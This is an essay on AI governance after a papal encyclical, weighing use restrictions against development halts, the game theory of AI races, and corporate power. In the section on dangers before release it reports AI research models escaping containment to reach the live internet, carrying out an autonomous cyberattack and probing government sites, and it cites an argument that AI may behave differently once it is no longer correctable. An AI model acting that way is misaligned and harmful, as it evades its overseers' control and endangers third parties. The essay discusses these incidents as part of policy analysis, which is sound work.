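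Companion apps can comfort people in the short term, but it is unknown whether they harm teenagers over months or years. Researchers could not ethically assign vulnerable 14-year-olds to use such an app. They could compare how young users fared before and after Character.AI's age limit, if the new owner or a court gave them access to suitably protected records.

The case also shows the danger of relying on lawsuits. Families had to lose a child before they could sue, and a company that sells for $32 million cannot pay much to everyone it may have harmed. The intimate conversations of millions of people then became an asset for creditors to sell, and few users would have considered that risk when they signed up.

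A condition may not be enough either. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This prevents one kind of deception, but Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up, and people can become attached to something they know is artificial.

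### Wrong even when it works

A nudification app does more harm the better it works. No accuracy test or human supervisor could make it acceptable, because its purpose is wrong. This suggests that governments should forbid a use of AI if it would wrong people even when the system made no mistakes. A state that scored its citizens' loyalty and denied housing to critics would wrong them even if every score were correct.

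Using AI to score benefit claims need not be banned. A system that found genuine errors and gave families a fair chance to correct them would wrong nobody, and it would leave more money for others who need it. Conditions are enough if someone independent can check whether the institution meets them, and if the people affected can find out and object before the damage is permanent. The Dutch tax authority met neither requirement, so it should have had to stop using its model until it could meet both.

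Live facial recognition is a harder case, because the same cameras that find an abducted child can identify everyone at a demonstration. Whether it can safely be allowed under conditions depends on who enforces them. It may be enough for a judge to review each request, provided the police obey refusals. If a security service approves its own requests and keeps the records secret, outsiders can't check whether it follows the conditions, so a ban is safer, even though it will prevent some useful searches.

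Companion apps for children fail a different part of the test. Offering companionship to a lonely teenager is not wrong in itself, but a 13-year-old is poorly placed to notice manipulation or object to it, and parents rarely see the conversations. An age limit is reasonable until a company can show that its app does not exploit this vulnerability. The limit should have an end date and a plan for gathering evidence, because some teenagers it shuts out may have nobody else to talk to.

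## Who should control AI, and can anyone leave the race?

A government can restrict facial recognition or companion apps without settling who should decide which AI systems exist and how they behave. A handful of companies now make most of those decisions. In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo denies that technical power automatically brings a right to govern, and elsewhere he warns against a morality "determined by a few". Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* calls the encyclical "woefully dated", but agrees that a few private companies deciding the future of AI for everyone else is a real problem.

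### Power that nobody granted

When someone asks a chatbot about abortion or a disputed border, its developer has trained it to answer directly, describe several views or decline. Newspaper editors make similar choices, but readers can compare newspapers and know that they are reading somebody's opinion. If people in a hundred countries ask the same few models, a small group of employees has a large influence on how the world hears about the issue.

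Those employees may be conscientious, but Pettit explains in his account of domination why that is not enough. In his example, a slave with a kind master still has to watch the master's moods and stay in favour. Pettit concludes that people are free only if they share control over whoever has the power to interfere with them. A firm that builds its product on one company's model is in a similar but far milder position, because the supplier could raise the price, change the model or close the account.

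The philosopher Seth Lazar has applied similar reasoning to technology companies. He asks what they use their power for, how they exercise it and whether they are the right ones to hold it. A platform that removes only harmful posts, under published rules and with a right of appeal, does well on the first two questions. It may still fail on the third if nobody with the authority to let a private company regulate public speech ever did so.

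The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied to Leo on the day he presented the encyclical. Its *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026) points out that technology companies often benefit from scale, and argues that concentration alone is not evidence of "malign intent or inevitable social harm". That is true, but Pettit's objection applies even to a kind master. To answer it, ITIF would have to show that people outside the companies can already keep them in check.

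Defenders of the companies can argue that users agree to the terms and can switch to a competitor, that shareholders elect the directors, and that parliaments can pass a law whenever they like. Switching protects someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers, but not a job applicant whose prospective employer chose the screening software, because the applicant was never a customer. Shareholders can consent only for themselves, and some have little control anyway. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes with a small minority of the shares.

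Legislation is the best of the three replies. A company that a parliament can overrule does not fully govern, and the EU's ban on nudification apps shows that lawmakers sometimes do overrule companies. But the power to legislate protects people only if legislators use it, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the US Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

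Companies could also share the benefits of AI without sharing control. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a right to say how it is governed. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept obstetric forceps secret for generations while women died in childbirth, with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Drivers had no say in Volvo's decision, but that hardly mattered because a seat belt makes no decisions about its wearer. An AI company that gave its models away would largely meet the claim to benefit, but people whose loans and jobs depended on those models would still need a say in how they were governed.

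### Olah's admission

Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the Vatican in May, conceded part of Leo's case. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works within "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial survival, the wish to stay at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He said these would influence even sincere people, so the world needs informed critics "who will tell the labs when we are failing".

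Olah's admission is useful evidence because he knows these pressures firsthand, though it did Anthropic little harm, since it applied equally to every competitor. His remedy, criticism, is weaker than his diagnosis because a critic can tell a company that its model is dangerous but can't stop the release.

Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*, quotes Amodei as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Outsiders need that information, but a company can end access that it grants voluntarily. A law would give evaluators a right to that access. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies, and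 in November he published proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but this is a good reason for someone else to decide how fast AI development should go.

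### Why both sides race

Good intentions also have limited effect on a company or state that fears a rival. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous kind of AI or race to build it. Each pair of numbers below gives A's result first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
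| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to present the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, and then argues against it.

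Verification can change the result. Suppose each state holds back unless it detects the other racing, and any cheating that inspectors detect is found early enough for the other side to catch up, leaving both with a payoff of 2. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, a state that cheats on a cooperating rival expects 8 − 6*p*. That is less than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint once *p* exceeds one third, so inspectors can miss most violations and still deter them. But a state that is sure its rival will race should still race too. Verification therefore gives the game two stable outcomes instead of one, and which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other.

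Repeated play works in much the same way. If the states face the same choice every year, and each holds back until the other races and then races for good, a state that cheats gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later year. With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-three chance each year that the contest will continue. But the threat of later losses won't deter a government that expects the first AGI to end the contest.

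Fear of a shared disaster can be even more effective. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster if one side races and a 15% chance if both do, and that disaster would cost each side the same amount:

- If the cost is below 20, racing remains the best choice whatever the other side does.
- Between 20 and 40, each side does best by copying the other.
- Above 40, each side does best by holding back, even if the other races.

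Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, because losing the race is so bad for them and the disaster would hit everyone. For example, if the chance of disaster is 10% whether one side races or both do, a state that expects its rival to race is no safer if it holds back, so it races however bad the disaster would be. The decision to race therefore depends on whether leaders believe their own restraint would make the world safer, as well as on how bad they think a disaster would be.

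### How competition erodes safety

The table treats racing as a single choice, but developers can also race by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each team has a randomly set capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

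If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and μ is the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. More teams mean less safety because a team that cuts corners makes the outcome more dangerous only if it wins. With many rivals it will probably lose, so it gives the danger less weight. With μ set at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

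| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, all capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, all capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

The model's results show how much rivalry could matter even if every team had the same technical skill. In the model, halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about each other's capability removes the danger entirely. These results are not forecasts, since the model has a single winner and no regulator.

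When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a race is most dangerous when it is close. This complicates the case for verification. Inspectors could help to end a race by revealing only whether each side is keeping to a limit, but revealing how good each side's models are could make it worse. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that rivals who hide everything find it hard to trust each other.

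### Is it an arms race?

Some critics think the comparison with an arms race is mistaken. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that spending on military AI was too small a part of defence budgets to meet the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals build up their forces abnormally fast in response to each other. Much of the money in AI still goes into commercial products, and one country's better medical software does not harm another.

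In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI. A country could have the best language model and still lack factories, energy or engineers. Bauschard doubts that a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination.

Talk of a race may also help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. Many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed by 1961 that it had only a few, but the United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built more of its own.

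The criticism is harder to accept now than in 2018, because leaders openly describe AI as a contest to win. But it does identify a gap in the payoff table, which leaves out leaders' beliefs. Leaders act on the payoffs they think they face, so a mistaken belief that second place means ruin can produce a real race.

### The argument from rival states

President Trump told reporters "Whoever wins AI wins" the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted "some guardrails" but did not want America to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China". In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, write that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military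 technology. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would honor one.

Their reasoning amounts to this:

1. Leadership in AI can give a state a decisive advantage in war, intelligence and industry.
2. Authoritarian rivals will not give up that advantage because democracies do, and nobody can yet reliably check whether they have.
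3. Democratic governments answer to voters, courts and a free press, so they are less likely to abuse it.
4. If only democracies hold back, they hand the advantage to the governments most likely to abuse it.

Anyone who worries about domination has to take this argument seriously. A Taiwanese voter has more to fear from a Chinese invasion than from an American software company. History supports the second premise, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. Amodei, who wants slower progress, accepts that refusing to build AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Bauschard, who thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger of a Chinese lead, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues.

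However, the argument applies only to democracies that hold back alone, whereas Leo asks for a framework that all states share. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the same slowdown proposal an American strategy of containment. A slowdown cannot give each country an advantage over the other, so at least one government was wrong about who would gain. Two months later, Trump reported an agreement on "joint guardrails", which suggests that neither position was fixed.

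The first premise also applies to far fewer cases than officials imply. China gains nothing if a Dutch official has to hear a family's explanation before stopping its allowance, or if companion apps have an age limit. The argument applies fully only where delay would weaken a country against an enemy, as with air defence or the most capable general models, and people who cite China against every rule are applying it too broadly.

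Trump himself weakened the third premise when he said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). Democracies are safer holders of power because their leaders face limits that do not depend on character, but under the arrangement Trump described, Americans would have to rely on the president's goodwill.

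Racing may not benefit the country that races either. *Against racing to AGI* argues that such a country sacrifices safety for speed, probably overestimates the prize and makes its opponents more likely to race as well. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Amodei proposes using some of the time that a lead provides for safety work. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. That is plausible if the lead is large, but a country that is only a few months ahead needs its rival's agreement to slow down for a year.

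### Breaking up control or limiting access

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best way to reduce the number of teams is for them to merge. Such mergers are hard to reconcile with Leo's call to end monopolies and make AI "accessible", and so are rules that limit who may hold a dangerous technology.

Anyone can download an open-weight model. Once people have a copy, the developer can't raise the price, cut them off or change the model without their consent. By Pettit's standard, this makes them freer. Researchers can also examine the model and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list releasing models as one way to spread the benefits of advanced AI.

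Nobody can recall the copies of an AI model once people have downloaded it. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. A year later Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an earlier Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. A licence condition is hard to enforce against someone who already has the file and lives beyond the reach of the developer's courts.

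Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines and other software. That is the right comparison, but the answer changes as models improve. By this standard, there is a case for releasing a model that writes poetry or translates between minor languages, and a strong case against releasing the first model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

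Nor does openness end the power of the few. The developer still decides what to train and whether to release the next version, and people who download a large model need expensive chips to run it. Three arrangements divide these powers differently:

| | Who can refuse you access? | Who sets the limits on use? | Can anyone withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company sells access | The company | The company, within the law | Yes |
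| Open weights | Nobody, if you can run it | In practice, whoever has a copy | No |
| Licensed operators with a duty to serve all lawful users | The operator, for reasons set by law | Legislators and a regulator | Yes |

Leo's comparison with nuclear energy points to the last arrangement. Millions of people use electricity from reactors, but very few may run one. For the most dangerous models, this arrangement would satisfy more of paragraph 110 than open release would, provided "accessible" means access to the service and not to the weights. It would also give the state a great deal of power, so courts and independent inspectors would have to be able to check the regulator. For less capable models, openness does more to limit domination and adds little danger, so governments have no good reason to prevent it.

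### What the companies build

More competitors or a better regulator might still leave every company trying to build the same thing. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, raises this concern in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026). He welcomes Pope Leo's view that technology is never neutral, but says Leo does not press the most important question, what AI should be designed to do. Acemoglu thinks the industry is trying to imitate people and automate their tasks. He would rather have systems that do what people cannot, such as diagnostic tools for electricians or software that helps nurses interpret symptoms.

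Acemoglu rejects the idea that governments can let companies automate work and then redistribute the proceeds. He argues that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top, removed many middle-skill jobs and produced disappointing productivity growth. He expects worse for poorer countries, where a decent job is often the only dependable way out of poverty. Olah also said at the Vatican that AI development is concentrated in a few wealthy nations and that no mechanism exists for sharing its gains with the rest of the world.

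Acemoglu's remedies in *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, Arab News' reprint of the essay, are more concrete than Leo's. They include antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements human work, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over their data. Antitrust action alone would not change what AI is for, because five companies can sell software that replaces nurses as easily as one can.

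It is hard to write a law that distinguishes between helping workers and replacing them. Software that lets one nurse do the work of three helps her but threatens two colleagues' jobs, unless the hospital uses the time saved to treat more patients. Officials who approved or rejected designs on this basis would also gain wide discretion over private research. Public hospitals and schools can avoid much of this difficulty by buying systems that their own nurses and teachers have tried and found useful, while leaving companies free to build something else.

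## How does restricting use differ from halting development?

Halting development differs from restricting use in what it limits, what triggers the limit, how long it lasts and what people may still do. Some people want to stop training because better software for nurses does not stop a laboratory from training a system its own staff may be unable to control. They often quote Leo in support.

A restriction on use applies when someone uses AI for a restricted purpose, however old or simple the system is. The EU's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions covers a call centre's ten-year-old program as well as the newest model. The ban has no end date, and the call centre may still use AI for other purposes, such as translating its letters.

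A halt on development limits what companies may build. It applies when a system passes a certain level of capability, or when training it takes more than a set amount of computing power, before anyone has decided what the system is for. It lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. Meanwhile, people may keep using existing systems, including for harmful purposes.

### Three proposals for a halt

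In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000 people, asked all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

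No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched a new AI company that July. The proposal also had two weaknesses that later campaigners tried to avoid. It gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4, and it set a minimum length for the pause without setting conditions for ending it. A laboratory could have spent the six months buying chips and then trained a larger model.

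The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, sets conditions instead of a time period. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the ban to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI.

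Scientists could in principle meet the first condition with evidence. The second requires public consent, so a superintelligence that every expert thought safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it. This is close to Leo's view that technical power gives no one the right to govern. But the one-sentence statement leaves open who would measure consensus or consent, and how a developer could know before training a model that it would be superintelligent.

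Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone, and that nobody would get a second try. They want a treaty that puts the world's most powerful chips under international monitoring. They suggest a very low threshold, making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside that system. They would also ban publishing research on more powerful or efficient AI methods. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, other countries would have to be ready to destroy it, even at the risk of war.

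If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, their measures are proportionate. They would still be hard to reconcile with disarming AI in Leo's sense, because the treaty would ultimately depend on a threat of force, and he regards security based on such threats as an error.

### The positions applied to five cases

| Case | Rules on use | Halt on development |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a larger general model | Permit it; the rules apply when someone puts the model to work | Forbids it above the chosen limit |
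| A drone picks and attacks people using an old model | Forbid it, if states ban such weapons | Permits it |
| A tax office scores benefit claims | Permit it on conditions, such as a hearing for the family | Permits it |
| A laboratory builds a medical model | Permit it, with testing before patients depend on it | Permits it, unless its training exceeds a computing limit |
| An AI does AI research inside a laboratory | Usually miss it, but could cover it | Forbids it if the work leads to more capable systems |

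The two positions differ most clearly on the larger general model, though advocates of a halt disagree about it too. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would bar anyone from training it. The ban in the 2025 statement would apply only to developing superintelligence, and a company could always say that its next model was only one step beyond the last. A computing limit is easier to apply because an inspector can check it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

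Halting AI development would not remove the danger from drones that recognise human figures. That recognition takes a small processor and software that armies have had for years, so the drones would keep flying even if every laboratory in the world stopped work tomorrow. The benefits system is less deadly, but a halt would leave it in place too. Someone who wants a halt can also want a fair hearing for families accused of fraud, but they would need a separate law to get it.

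Most medical models are too small for a halt to affect, but some are not. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations to train ESM3, which designs proteins and could help researchers find new drugs. The strictest limits that researchers have proposed would have forbidden it, although it cannot hold a conversation or write software. A halt could exempt specialised models like this one, but inspectors would have to check that they really are specialised. The company also removed data on viruses before publishing a version of ESM3, in case someone tried to design a dangerous virus with it. That danger depends on who uses the model and for what, so rules on use and access address it better than a computing limit.

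An AI that does AI research may never reach a customer, but its makers still use it to write code and run experiments that help produce the next model. Laws tend to miss this internal use because legislators write them with products in mind. The EU's AI Act, for instance, mostly leaves out research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Legislators can cover it, though. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, required the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. People who want to restrict dangerous uses have good reason to regulate AI research done by AI because it is one of those uses, and so do people who want to halt development, because it may be the quickest route to systems that nobody can control.

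### Leo on the pace of AI

Leo's position is much nearer to restraint on use, though his remarks on speed leave room for a broader reading. In the encyclical he defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as responsible care rather than opposition to progress. Hospitals, armies and schools could all adopt AI more slowly while laboratories trained whatever they liked. A headline on the day of publication, NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026), replaced "adopting" with "developing", which turns advice to users into a demand on laboratories.

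The headline misreads that sentence, but it is not an absurd reading of the letter. Elsewhere Leo asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", and he doesn't limit this to adoption. He wants to slow down because technology grows faster than the norms, safeguards and institutions that should govern it, and slower training would narrow that gap too. Someone could therefore accept what Leo says about pace and conclude that governments should pause development, but they would be adding a judgment he doesn't make about the danger of new models.

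PauseAI, a campaign group active in 15 countries, took that step the day after the encyclical appeared. PauseAI's *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo* quotes Leo's line about slowing things down, his attack on the race for dominance and his alarm at the "remarkable pace" of development. It also quotes his assurance, awkward for PauseAI, that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology. It urges readers to sign the superintelligence statement and to write to their representatives demanding a pause, neither of which Leo had asked for.

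PauseAI and Leo agree that a few companies are making decisions for everyone without consent. But several of the passages PauseAI quotes are about companies sacrificing jobs for profit and owners building their own morality into their systems. Companies can do both with the models they already have, so a pause on the most dangerous systems would not deal with either problem.

The question returned in September 2026, as alarm about AI grew. In *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, published in the Jesuit magazine America, Wysocki (2026) wrote that the pope had been talking about a pause long before then. That is fair if a pause includes slower adoption or more time for politics to catch up, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the encyclical calls for laboratories to stop training models.

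On 28 September, during Leo's flight home from France, a journalist asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that Leo said people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that it was irresponsible to ignore them. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to meet and look at what was happening and what might come. He also said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

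Pope Leo neither demanded a halt in those remarks nor ruled one out. The Vatican's conduct fits restricting use, since it would hardly need to coordinate its use of a technology it thought should not exist. It has set up a commission on AI, at first to coordinate how Vatican City uses the technology and to examine its risks and benefits (Peterson, 2026, *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*).

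### Dangers that arise before release

Advocates of a halt object that rules on use apply too late. Olah described the technical reason at the presentation of the encyclical. Engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, he said, whereas AI models are "grown". Developers find out much of what a model can do by testing it after they have trained it. Before the model has any customers, it may attack other computers during a test, thieves may steal it, or its developers may use it to help build its successor.

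OpenAI provided an example on 20 September 2026. One of its research models, which was supposed to do a search task using a stored copy of the web, got past the restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to the company's statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

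A ban on harmful uses would not have helped, because OpenAI had given the model an ordinary task. The company's own precautions also failed. It admitted that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

A similar failure had already led OpenAI to pause some of its AI training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported in August that the pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then improved its security, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient.

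These events show that a laboratory sometimes has to stop before anyone has used its model for harm. They are much weaker evidence that every laboratory should stop building larger models. The September model gained only limited access, and OpenAI took eleven days to deal with the problem. A government could require any laboratory that has such a failure to stop, repair and retest in the same way, without limiting the size of models.

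Someone who wants a halt would answer that OpenAI had also made repairs after the first attack. Engineers repair the gaps they know about, and a more capable model may be better than they are at finding others. This objection is reasonable because the company had already been wrongly confident once. How strong it is depends on whether containment improves faster than the models do, and two incidents at one company are too little evidence to tell.

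### What a halt costs and what it misses

Most uses of a larger general model would be harmless or useful, such as translating documents, writing software or checking a contract for errors. A halt prevents all of these uses to avoid the harm that a few people might do with the model, or that it might do by itself. Patients who could have benefited from the model would be among those harmed by the delay. A ban on a particular use sacrifices much less because it leaves the other uses available.

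A halt would also be hard to obtain. Before the encyclical appeared, Religion News Service asked Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes AI products for the Catholic Church, what would happen if the pope called for one. He said Leo would "basically just be wasting his time", because AI is a geopolitical issue and China and the United States would not pause. Sanders has a commercial interest in AI, but his prediction has held up so far. In September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", in the same week that he met President Xi and agreed to share information about AI dangers. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump's reason was that opponents wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China.

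A halt on developing the largest models would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous drones, because inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a software setting. The main difficulty with a halt is getting rivals to agree to it.

The most serious defect of halting development alone is that old systems remain in use. If every AI laboratory had stopped work in April 2013, the Dutch tax authority could still have used its risk model against families for the next seven years. A halt might also increase the pressure to find new uses for existing systems, since a company that can't sell a better model will try to sell more of the one it has. This counts against campaigners who treat a halt as a substitute for rules on use, but not against having both.

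### The slowdown that AI companies want

Condon reports that by the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for slower development. Anthropic's Amodei gave the more urgent warning, saying that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He wanted a coordinated slowdown, with outside evaluators inside the companies, to give safety work time to catch up.

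Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed calls to slow work on the most advanced models. Silverman reports that Altman warned AI could go "very badly" if people lost control of the future to it, or if too much power ended up with one person or company. He added that competition must not become an excuse for recklessness. Leo also fears that concentration of power. It is an odd warning for Altman to give, since OpenAI is one of the few companies that could acquire such power.

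Some people inside the industry thought the companies' conduct did not match these statements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic replied that it had been open about the risks and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

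A slowdown is a weaker demand than a halt. The companies would keep building more capable systems, but more slowly, and they would not have to wait for the scientific consensus and public consent that the 2025 statement requires. It also matters who decides when work may continue. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so it would make that decision itself. It expects to have to pause again.

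A company that sets its own conditions can also withdraw them. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models grew faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* complains that it did so while winning praise for resisting the Pentagon. A company can consistently refuse to stop alone while asking everyone to slow down together, since stopping alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the episode shows that a company may drop a voluntary promise to pause when keeping it would hurt the company, which is when the promise would be needed.

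### Combining the two

Governments could adopt both kinds of rule, because they apply at different times. A ban on machines that choose human targets can start now and cover every model, old or new. A separate law could require a licence before anyone trains a model above some limit. The licence would set conditions for containing the model and using it inside the laboratory, and specify which test results require the developer to stop. Someone outside the company would decide whether work could resume. Development would continue except where a developer could not meet the conditions.

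In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments that joined the DNA of different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and kept some experiments off limits. The pause worked partly because it was narrow and had a clear purpose. It also had advantages that a pause on AI would lack. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, governments paid for most of it, and no company had yet invested billions of dollars in the result.

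A system that combined restrictions on use with a halt to development would satisfy many people on both sides. It would cover AI used in drones and tax offices, which a halt does not cover, and research models inside the laboratory, which most rules on use do not cover. It would exempt a protein model that posed no comparable danger.

Licensing would not satisfy everyone about the larger general model, even if the developer met every condition and passed every test. Someone who wants only restraint on use would let the training go ahead, and so would most supporters of licensing. Those who signed the 2025 statement would want to know whether the model was a step towards superintelligence and, if so, whether the public had agreed to it. Yudkowsky and Soares would still oppose the training. They think a system may behave well while people can correct it and differently once they can't, so no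 test on the weaker system could justify building the stronger one. A licence would be of little use to them because it depends on a regulator recognising the danger in time.

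## What do supporters of continued deployment reply?

Many people who build, sell or study AI think even licensing the training of models goes too far. They want companies, hospitals and governments to keep deploying AI. Some think AI is less exceptional than its critics believe, or that delaying it leads to deaths. Others think developers learn to make AI safe by releasing it, or that regulation tends to fail or to help the largest companies.

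### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential version of the first argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor.

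They argue that a new capability affects the world only after several stages. First researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations change how they work. In a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave the example of large language models. Researchers invented them, companies built them into code editors, and individuals began making simple apps. The last stage would be software tailored to each user.

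Each stage in the spread of a technology takes time. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines to gain much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious, because regulators and professional caution hold it back. Benefits and harms both come mainly from use, so governments have time to respond even if laboratories advance quickly.

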